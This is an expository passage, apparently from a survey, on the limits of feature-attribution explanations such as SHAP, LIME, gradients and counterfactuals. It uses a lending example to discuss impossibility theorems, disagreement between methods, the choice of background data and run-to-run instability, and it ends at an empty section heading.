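The evidence counts against using any of these scores to rank explanation methods in general. A score may still be useful if the tester states what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader, makes only changes that produce realistic inputs, and checks that random explanations score clearly worse. Credit data suit this kind of test better than text or photographs, because the income on an application can change without making the application unrealistic, while deleting half the words of a judgment leaves an abnormal text.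 Even in credit data, some combinations of values never occur, such as a large mortgage held by someone with no recorded income.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of similar inputs, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so critics can always find a case where it is wrong. A lender that checked groups of applicants separately could learn that its explanations are accurate for most applicants but poor for those close to the approval threshold, which a single average would hide.

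## What can be concluded about a model from its explanations

People usually want an explanation of one output to help them predict other outputs. A rejected applicant who sees a negative number next to "income" wants to know whether a higher income would help. An engineer who sees a hospital's tag highlighted on an X-ray wants to know whether the model would fail at another hospital. Even a faithful explanation may not answer these questions, and researchers have proved that this is common when the model is allowed to be complex.

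### What the sign of an attribution shows

Readers often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the score, and a negative one to mean that raising it would lower the score. A model with one feature is enough to show how this can go wrong. Take f(x) = x² − x and the input x = 1, with background data whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6. The model returns 0 for this input and 0.6 on average over the background data. SHAP gives the only feature the whole difference (E stands for the average over the background data):

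φ = f(1) − E[f(X)] = 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

Raising x to 1.1 increases the output to 1.21 − 1.1 = 0.11, even though the negative sign suggests that the output would fall.

An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. For the model 2.5x² − x, the output at x = 1 and the average output are both 1.5, so the attribution is 0. But moving x to 1.1 raises the output to 1.925. Both attributions are correct comparisons with the average, but they don't measure the slope at x = 1.

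Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied models of the form ax² − x, which include the two above. With the same background data, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution. They proved that the signs disagree at least a quarter of the time for higher powers of x as well, under a similar condition on the background data.

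Published research contains conclusions of this kind. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model, for instance that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome.

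Ragodos and colleagues also explain why SHAP's signs can mislead even when the model is linear. In a linear model, the attribution is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. A below-average income therefore gets a negative attribution even if a higher income always raises the model's output. Dividing the attribution by that difference recovers the coefficient. This doesn't work for x² − x, where the difference is 1 and the result is still −0.6, so the division helps only a reader who already knows that the model is roughly linear.

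### Why no reading of the numbers works in general

Somebody might hope to find a cleverer way to read the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that none exists unless the user knows more about the model. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** This is the property from the first section that the attributions add up: Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

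SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. The theorem also assumes that the feature can take any value in an interval around the input, and that some of the background data lies outside this interval. Finally, it assumes that for any behaviour the user wants to ask about inside the interval, the class of possible models contains some that behave this way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

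Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as income increases slightly. The user sees the attribution φ and applies some rule h, which gives the probability of answering "falls". Specificity and sensitivity measure how well the rule does in the worst case:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) among models that rise

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) among models that fall

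The theorem states that, whatever the rule:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect rule would score 2. Tossing a coin scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and so does giving the same answer every time.

Two small models show how the proof works. The applicant's feature has the value 1, the background data is a single case with the value 0, and the user asks about values between 0.9 and 1.1. Each model's output is linear between the points in the table.

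| Value of the feature | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output of model B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Raising the feature from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The attribution is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for both, so any rule based on the attribution must treat A and B the same way. If the rule predicts a fall with probability t, it is right about B with probability t and right about A with probability 1 − t, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

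The general proof builds such a pair for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart. It keeps the chosen behaviour inside the interval and changes the slope of the line outside it until the average output produces the desired attribution. Completeness determines the attribution of a one-feature function, and linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

This theorem assumes that the user already knows the method, the input and the background data, so publishing them would not remove the difficulty. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Readers could learn from a completed checklist that −0.6 is a comparison with the average, but not what happens at x = 1.1.

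The difficulty also remains when the model's slope is limited. The slopes of A and B never exceed 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their proof still works with such a limit.

### Tests on trained networks

A rule that fails on A and B might still be right about most of the models that people actually train. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three collections of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples. They used the attributions for two tasks:

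- **Recourse.** The user must say whether raising or lowering a feature would give a higher output. The researchers found the right answer by shifting the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction. The user's rule was to answer "raising" if the attribution exceeded a threshold.
- **Spurious features.** The user must say whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The right answer was yes if shifting the feature moved the output more than it did for 80% of comparison cases. The rule was to answer yes if the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, exceeded a threshold.

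Across the 40 thresholds tried for each task, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The recourse results for SHAP partly reflect the rule. If a network had learned an exactly linear function, SHAP's sign would depend on whether the person's value was above or below average, so a rule that looked only at the attribution would be right about half the time. A user who also knew the person's value could always work out the direction. This may also be why integrated gradients generally did better with a baseline at each feature's minimum than at its average. Measured from the minimum, every difference is positive, so in a linear model the attribution has the same sign as the coefficient.

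The experiment is therefore good evidence against the usual way of reading SHAP, but weaker evidence that SHAP values contain nothing useful about trained networks. The image results are also about single pixels, whereas people normally look at whole regions of a saliency map.

### Looking for a fault that nobody suspects

Engineers also use explanations to find faults. In the newsgroup example from the LIME paper, the word "Posting" stood out because it obviously had nothing to do with religion. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal such a fault when the user doesn't know what to look for.

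In one study, researchers planted false clues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The clue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class of the training images, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check whether a model had learned to rely on a clue, they added it to new images and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried the clue in training. They counted a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every clue and class.

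They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the clue, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, the maps of faulty models scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But normal models, which ignored the tag, had maps that scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could easily conclude that a normal model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's dependence on the blur.

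An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert this engineer, but their figures are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty and normal models' maps on hand X-rays without the tag was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they class as weak. So the maps did differ, but an engineer normally has no second model to compare with.

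Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are very hard to interpret. In their simple test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965, while an ideal map scored 1. They instead trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it was faulty. For each planted clue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models and kept 30 of each to test the classifier.

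With maps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. Guessing would give 50%. On the second collection, it succeeded even with images that lacked the clue and came from unaffected classes, where a person would see nothing unusual.

The maps therefore contain evidence of the fault, even though people miss it. But the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same planted clue, so somebody had to know about the fault to build the classifier. The experiment does not show that a classifier could find a kind of fault that was absent from its training data.

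Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before. Participants who had not been warned about false clues gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with none, so explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned, only those using concept activation rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2. This method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, so the user must already have a suspicion to test.

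### Explanations that rule nothing out

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover gradients, anchors or counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues use a broader criterion that applies to all of them. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, for a recipient who has already seen the prediction.

The definition starts from what the recipient already knows, which is that the model belongs to some class of functions F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The prediction and the explanation for an input x₀ then narrow the class in two steps:

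F_predict = the functions in F that give the same output as the model at x₀

F_explain = the functions in F_predict that also fit the explanation at x₀

Now draw some other inputs at random and list every combination of outputs that the functions in each set can produce on them. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. (The first version of the paper, from August 2025, compared how well the two sets could fit random labels. The revision of November 2026 uses the definition given here, which makes the negative results stronger.)

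The two-feature lending model from the first section has four cases, so there are 16 ways to assign approval or refusal to them. Eight of these approve the applicant with a steady income and no arrears, so F_predict contains eight models.

| Explanation | Models that remain possible |
|---|---|
| SHAP: 3/8 for each feature | 1 |
| Counterfactual: without a steady income, refusal | 4 |
| Anchor: steady income and no arrears, precision 1 | 8 |

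The SHAP values add up to 3/4, so the average score must be 1/4, which means the lender approves only this one case. The applicant's own case is the only one that meets both of the anchor's conditions, so the anchor only repeats the prediction. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation tautological and point out that it is perfectly faithful but useless.

SHAP does so well here because there are only four possible inputs. The results are very different when features can take any value on a scale and the model may be complex. In the table, "steepness" means how fast the output can change.

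| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the gradient changes; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
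| Anchor with precision 1 | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions of limited steepness, if the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The negative results all rely on the fact that a rich class contains functions that fit the explanation in one small part of the input space and take any values on the other inputs drawn. For a gradient, the function only needs the right slope in a tiny region around x₀. SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. But a deep tree can still put a tiny box around each of the other inputs, assign any output inside it, and leave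 the SHAP values unchanged. Seeing any finite number of explanations doesn't help either, provided that, for anchors, the rules do not overlap.

SHAP recovers feature contributions almost perfectly when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, so its failure on these models is surprising. It fails because, if the function for income may be a tree of any depth, the contribution of an income of £30,000 does not restrict that of £30,001. An applicant can therefore infer nothing certain about a slightly different application, even from a faithful explanation.

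The gradient result is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that gradients always reveal whether a model reacts to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues take a given model and choose a distance so short that the model is almost a straight line over it. Günther and colleagues instead construct the model after the other inputs are fixed, so they can make it bend before it reaches the nearest one.

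The function sin(1000x)/1000 illustrates both results. Its gradient at 0 is 1, and a step of 0.0001 raises the output by almost exactly 0.0001. For a step of 0.1, extrapolating from the gradient gives a rise of 0.1, but the output never exceeds 0.001. The proof in Bilodeau and colleagues chooses a distance for each model, although their proposition is worded as if one distance would work for every model. With a single distance, gradients would fail in a rich class of models, because a model that is flat everywhere has the same gradient at the input as one that is flat only there. Applicants usually have a fixed change in mind, such as £1,000 of extra income, so the negative result describes their situation better.

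The definition of informativeness is strict, since an explanation must exclude something with certainty. An anchor with a true precision of 95% is formally uninformative for trees of any depth, because any finite set of inputs that meet its rule could all belong to the 5% of exceptions. But for a given model, the probability that ten such inputs drawn at random are all exceptions is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion.

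Günther and colleagues hold that an uninformative explanation supports no reliable conclusion about other inputs, but they leave very probable conclusions to future research. Their view is therefore too strong for anchors, which can support such conclusions. SHAP values also reveal the average output of even the deepest tree, though applicants rarely want to know that.

### Whether real models are as free as the theorems assume

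Both groups of researchers consider everything that a class of models could contain, without accounting for how a model is trained. A particular training procedure applied to real data may seldom produce functions that bend sharply near an applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on tabular data give this view some support. Gradients could hardly have been more accurate than guessing for changes of up to 10% of a feature's range if the networks' outputs had bent back and forth over much shorter distances. The researchers also suspect that networks trained on tables can be quite simple.

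Other models are less smooth. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, whose decision changes back a tiny distance from the counterfactual. An applicant whose change was slightly larger or smaller than the one suggested could still be refused.

Every real decision tree also has a maximum depth, so it belongs to one of the classes for which SHAP is informative. This offers limited reassurance for deep trees, because the proof requires enough inputs to use up all of a tree's leaves, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves.

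The definition also doesn't specify what the recipient learns. Suppose that low, middle and high incomes are equally common. One shallow tree scores them 0, 1/2 and 1, and another scores them 1, 1/2 and 0. SHAP gives a middle income an attribution of 0 in both trees, so an applicant with that income can't tell from the attribution whether earning more would raise or lower the score.

What the recipient knows about the model matters as much as the model itself. An engineer at the bank may know that the model is a shallow tree, while the applicant knows only that it is a computer program. The same explanation can then be informative to the engineer but not to the applicant. Simplifying the model would help the applicant only if the bank also told them about it.

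### Explanations and tests that support a conclusion

A lender could attach a guarantee to its explanations. Günther and colleagues proved that, for functions of limited steepness, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius r and a rate δ. These guarantee that between any two points within distance r of the input, the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance between them. For a step h in one feature that stays within the radius, the guarantee limits the error of a forecast:

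| f(x + h) − f(x) − gradient × h | ≤ δh²/2

For the model x² − x at x = 1, the gradient is 1 and δ is 2, so a step of 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. The actual rise is 0.11. But δ is hard to establish. Queries alone can't do it, because the model could bend between the tested points, so the lender needs a proof based on the model's structure.

Rules and counterfactuals can also come with guarantees. When an anchor has a precision of exactly 1, the model makes the same decision for every input that meets the anchor's conditions, except possibly for a set of inputs with zero probability. A refused applicant who is given a counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest can conclude that no smaller change would lead to approval. Ordinary software provides neither guarantee, because it estimates precision from samples and searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving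 that it is the nearest.

A lender can also test directly whether a higher income would change a decision, by running the same application through the model with a higher income. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to determine which of their models relied on the hospital tag, and it showed this more clearly than any of the saliency maps.

Questions about a whole range of values take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a guarantee for models whose steepness has a known limit. The tester draws n values of a feature at random from the range and concludes that the model reacts to the feature if the output moves for any of them. A model that ignores the feature never causes a false alarm, so specificity is 1. For models that react by at least a given amount:

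sensitivity = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the smallest share of the range over which a reaction of that size must be visible, and it shrinks as the permitted steepness increases. Sensitivity approaches 1 as the number of queries increases, but SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing under the same limit on steepness.

The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that the tester varies together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to the features changes the model's output by more than 1%.

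Querying a model directly tests only what somebody thinks to test, so it cannot replace explanations in the search for unknown faults. Explanations may suggest what to test. The queries also have to be realistic. For example, a higher income may come with a new job, and a model that uses length of employment would respond to both changes.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers run extra tests of the model near the input, then state which conclusions an explanation supports and which it does not. It gives sample cards for counterfactuals in lending and SHAP values in medical diagnosis, but leaves open whether the cards would reduce misreadings. Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author of the informativeness results, is due to recommend adding valid interpretations to explanations in a talk on the European AI Act at the machine-learning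 conference NeurIPS on 10 December 2026, Sydney time.

Such statements would matter most to people who can't run the model themselves. Someone refused a loan, for example, depends on the lender to choose the relevant question, test it on the model and report the answer honestly.

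## Why one prediction can receive several explanations

A lender can get several explanations of one decision without changing the applicant's details. The lender may switch to another explanation method, compare the applicant with different background data, draw a different random sample or retrain the model. How much the difference matters depends on its cause. Random sampling adds error, which more computation can reduce. Two methods, or two sets of background data, usually answer different questions, so both explanations can be correct. A retrained model may actually reach its decisions differently.

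### How often methods disagree

Data scientists who use explanation methods often see them disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022, revised for a journal in 2024) interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 (84%) had often seen methods disagree. All 25 already used explanation methods in their daily work, so these figures describe experienced users.

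The interviewees mostly compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the numbers were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value mean different things. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement.

Suppose a lender's linear model multiplies each of four standardized features by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The gradient explanation is the list of coefficients. SHAP, as the software usually computes it, multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value for that feature and the average value.

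| Feature | Applicant's difference from the average | Gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | −1.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Income | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Age | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Time in current job | +3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Ignoring signs, the top three features are debts, income and age for the gradient, and debts, time in job and income for SHAP.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
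| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both contain in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both contain in the same position and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders over all four features, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
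| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

Both explanations are exactly right. The signs for debts differ because the gradient shows the effect of more debt, while SHAP compares the applicant's low debts with the average. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They would have trusted the prediction only with the first. But a difference in sign between two methods does not by itself show that the model or either explanation is wrong.

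Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets of criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For methods that rely on random samples, they either increased the sample until the explanations settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling error probably accounts for little of the disagreement they found. On a neural network trained on the criminal records, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

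LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

The researchers also surveyed 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. They showed each person five pairs of explanations, picked because they disagreed strongly. When asked which explanation they would rely on, respondents often chose SHAP and rarely chose the gradient multiplied by the input. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third amounted to one explanation matching the respondent's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness.

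Fourteen respondents reported encountering disagreement in their own work. Seven of them settled it by personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to do so, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% who had no principled approach therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

### Methods that answer different questions

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a general account of why methods disagree. It shows that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the black-box model, but over different changes to the input. The table lists six of these methods.

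| Method | Changes over which it fits the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes to all the features |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes to all the features |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinking the whole input towards the baseline |
| LIME | Removing random sets of features, with more weight on variants close to the original |
| SHAP (general-purpose version) | Removing random sets of features, with weights from the Shapley formula |
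| Occlusion | Changing one feature at a time |

The methods also differ in what they are designed to match. LIME, SHAP and occlusion match the model's outputs, while the three gradient methods match its slopes.

In the one-feature model from the first section, whose output rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, no single slope correctly predicts the effects of both a small and a large decrease from x = 2. The gradient there is 0, which correctly predicts no change in the output if x falls to 1.9. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x over a distance of 2, an average slope of 1/2. That slope correctly predicts the fall to 0 at the baseline, but wrongly predicts a fall of 0.05 at x = 1.9.

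Han and colleagues proved that this always happens when the model is not linear. If even the best linear model is wrong by at least d for some input, then any linear explanation, however well it fits over one set of changes, is wrong by at least d over some other set. This is because every linear explanation is wrong by at least d for some input, and the other set only needs to include that input.

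Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account. On the criminal records, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed. For a linear model, gradients and SmoothGrad return the coefficients. The other two methods return each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature, if the baseline is zero.

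Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were linear. For features on a continuous scale, this criterion favours gradients and SmoothGrad over LIME and SHAP. The recommendation is not entirely neutral, because it treats a feature's coefficient as its contribution to a linear model, and other definitions of contribution are also reasonable.

Some disagreements do come from errors, so Sarpong and Commey propose checking for these before drawing any conclusion. The steps are:

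1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the background data and the way each method fills in absent features.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a run with many more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the earlier steps matches.

Even a disagreement that passes this check may not be an error. With the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the output of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers differently, and both calculations are exact. But Han and colleagues' account does not cover every method. Guided backpropagation does not fit any linear model in this sense, so nobody can defend its results as a good approximation over its own set of changes.

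Another proposal is to merge several explanations. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, combine the feature rankings of three methods for neural networks, including integrated gradients. They require a merged explanation to be no more robust than its most robust component, though merging can still protect against picking a less robust method. Merging also makes sense only if the methods measure the same thing. In the linear example, averaging the gradient's −0.5 for debts with SHAP's +0.6 gives 0.05, which describes neither the effect of more debt nor the applicant's advantage over the average.

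### The choice of background data

A single method can also give different answers if the background data changes. The lending model from the first section approves only applicants who have both a steady income and no arrears. An approved applicant gets these SHAP values:

| Background data | Steady income | No arrears |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant with neither advantage | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One applicant with a steady income and arrears | 0 | 1 |
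| One applicant with no steady income and no arrears | 1 | 0 |
| All four possible cases, equally common | 3/8 | 3/8 |

When the reference applicant also has a steady income, income can't explain why one applicant got the loan and the other did not, so arrears account for the whole difference. When the reference applicant has no steady income and is in arrears, both features would have to change for the loan to be approved, so each accounts for part of the difference.

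With several background rows, each feature's SHAP value is the average of the values it would get from each row alone. If the reference is an approved applicant, both features get 0 because there is no difference in prediction to explain. Averaging over the four possible references gives steady income a value of (1/2 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/8, as in the last line of the table.

Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence on background data a fault only if researchers don't state which data they used, or if they present the result as the only possible one. Otherwise, they consider the method to be working correctly. They cite earlier work in which integrated gradients gave most features a different sign with a baseline of zero than with a baseline at the average.

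The right reference depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who was refused a loan may want a comparison with people who got one, while an auditor may want a comparison with everyone who applied. If an explanation lists only the top features, the reader has to guess the reference.

### Features that go together

The background data raises a further problem when features are correlated. The usual SHAP procedure, independent filling (also called interventional or marginal), fills in absent features from any background row, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. The alternative, conditional filling (also called observational), uses only cases that match the applicant on the known features. Lundberg and Lee used conditional filling in their own definition.

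The choice can decide whether a feature that the model ignores gets any credit. Suppose a model approves every applicant with a steady income and uses no other feature. Half of all applicants have a steady income, half live in a wealthy district, and 90% of those with a steady income also live in a wealthy district. The following results are for an applicant with both.

| | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
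|---|---|---|
| Average score, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score, income known | 1 | 1 |
| Average score, district known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average score, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to steady income** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Attribution to district** | 0 | 0.2 |

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example of this kind to argue that conditional filling can mislead. The district gets 0.2 even though moving house would not change the model's output. However, the 0.2 does reflect the fact that a person who knew only the applicant's district could predict that output much better than a person who knew nothing about the applicant.

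Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the purpose. Independent filling is "true to the model", so it suits an applicant who wants to know how a particular bank's model treats an application. A scientist studying patterns in the data, who could have used any of several models to find them, should prefer conditional filling because it is "true to the data".

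Chen and colleagues tested the first claim on loans from the lending site LendingClub, using a logistic regression that predicted default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking from independent filling. The test confirms that independent filling answers this question, but the result was almost inevitable because they measured risk in log odds, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. In a linear model, the independent attribution is exactly the change that comes from setting the feature to its average.

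Chen and colleagues tested conditional filling on gene-activity data from patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, plus noise. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP values identified more of the 40 genes than independent SHAP values did, because the conditional values gave some credit to genes the model had dropped.

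Independent SHAP values recovered more of the true genes when the Lasso was replaced with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. This worked about as well as switching to conditional SHAP values, but preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while training the Elastic Net took seconds.

Both ways of filling in features have drawbacks. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that independent filling queries the model on combinations far from its training data, where its output may mean little. Conditional filling avoids this but requires estimating how all the features are related, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. This estimate is a second model, which may itself be wrong.

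The same paper gives a reason for crediting features the model doesn't use. A model that isn't given an applicant's race may still rely on a stand-in for it, as in redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues showed that conditional filling can reveal such links. When they trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, conditional SHAP values still gave body mass index some credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. They add that a simple check of correlations could also find stand-ins. With either method, an auditor would need further evidence, since credit for race could mean that the model relies on a stand-in for race or only that race is correlated with a legitimate feature.

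*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes the contrast between being true to the model and being true to the data, and argues that conditional values are both. It still recommends independent filling in court and conditional filling in a hospital, which is close to the advice of Chen and colleagues. For a refused applicant, the case for independent filling is stronger, because changing a feature the model ignores will not change the decision.

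### Repeated runs of one method

A lender that has chosen a method and a reference population may still get different explanations from one run to the next, because SHAP values depend on which background rows are randomly drawn. Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases where repeated runs of one method on the same task and input give different explanations.

Small changes in attributions can reverse the ranking of features. In the two-feature lending model, both features have an exact attribution of 3/8. If the software draws 100 rows at random from the four equally common cases, its estimate for each feature usually falls between 0.32 and 0.43. Steady income ranks first in about 47% of runs and the absence of arrears in another 47%, so if an applicant is told only the "main reason", chance determines which feature that is.

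Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens with trained models. They used two random seeds, numbers that control a program's random choices. One controlled the training of the model, and the other controlled the drawing of background rows. They changed one seed while holding the other fixed to compare the effect of retraining with the effect of rerunning SHAP. Five runs for each setting gave ten pairs of runs to compare for every person in the test data.

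The table shows what happened when 100 background rows were redrawn while the model stayed fixed. The model was an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | People in the test data | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
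| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the last dataset, where the model predicts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments, the three highest-ranked features also changed in 49% of pairs. These differences come from the background rows alone, because the data has only ten features and the software could evaluate all 1,024 possible sets of them. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 sets, so the software had to sample from these as well. Even with all the training data as background, the top three differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks under most ways of choosing the rows.

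A common measure of stability did not detect the problem. Hwang and colleagues also computed the straight-line distance between each pair of explanations and set a threshold based on randomly generated attributions. The share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset.

The results differ, at 0% and 49%, partly because one test is much stricter than the other. Any change in the top three counted as a difference. The distance threshold is based on the assumption that the sizes of the attributions add up to 0.4 on every dataset, which makes it about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit, but the average distance from an explanation that used all the training data was at most 0.01. Only 6.7% of borrowers in this dataset fell seriously behind, so most predictions are probably close to the average, which would make the attributions small and many of them nearly tied. Hwang and colleagues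 also suggest that small gaps between attributions may explain the changes in rank.

The 42.9% is therefore mostly a concern for ranked lists. When two features with almost the same value change places, it matters little to an engineer who can see the values, but a person who receives only the names of the top features can't tell that they were nearly tied.

Even a confident prediction can receive different explanations. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones in several types of model.

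Better ways of choosing the 100 rows help only partly. One recent method picks rows that together resemble the full data as closely as possible. It lowered the share of pairs with different top features on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%, but slightly raised the shares on the two smaller datasets. Another common option, K-means, sorts the training data into 100 clusters and uses one representative of each. Its explanations barely changed from run to run, but they often differed from those computed with all the training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with K-means, against 6% with random rows. A K-means representative need not be a real person in the data, because the software sets each feature separately, so K-means explanations are stable but measure something slightly different from full-data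 explanations.

Conditional filling doesn't remove the variation either. On the Diabetes data, it reduced the share of pairs with different top features from 7.1% to 5.2% for one neural network and from 9.0% to 5.8% for another.

LIME has a similar weakness. As Vascotto and colleagues point out, it draws new variants of the input each time it runs, so a coefficient can change in size or even in sign. In the lending example, LIME gives each feature a coefficient of 2/3 when the sample contains all four variants. But a small sample might contain only the original, the variant without a steady income and the variant with neither advantage. The linear model that fits these three perfectly gives steady income a coefficient of 1 and the absence of arrears 0. If the sample contains the variant with arrears instead of the one without a steady income, the two coefficients swap. Real samples are much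 larger, but they also have to cover many more features.

### Equally accurate models

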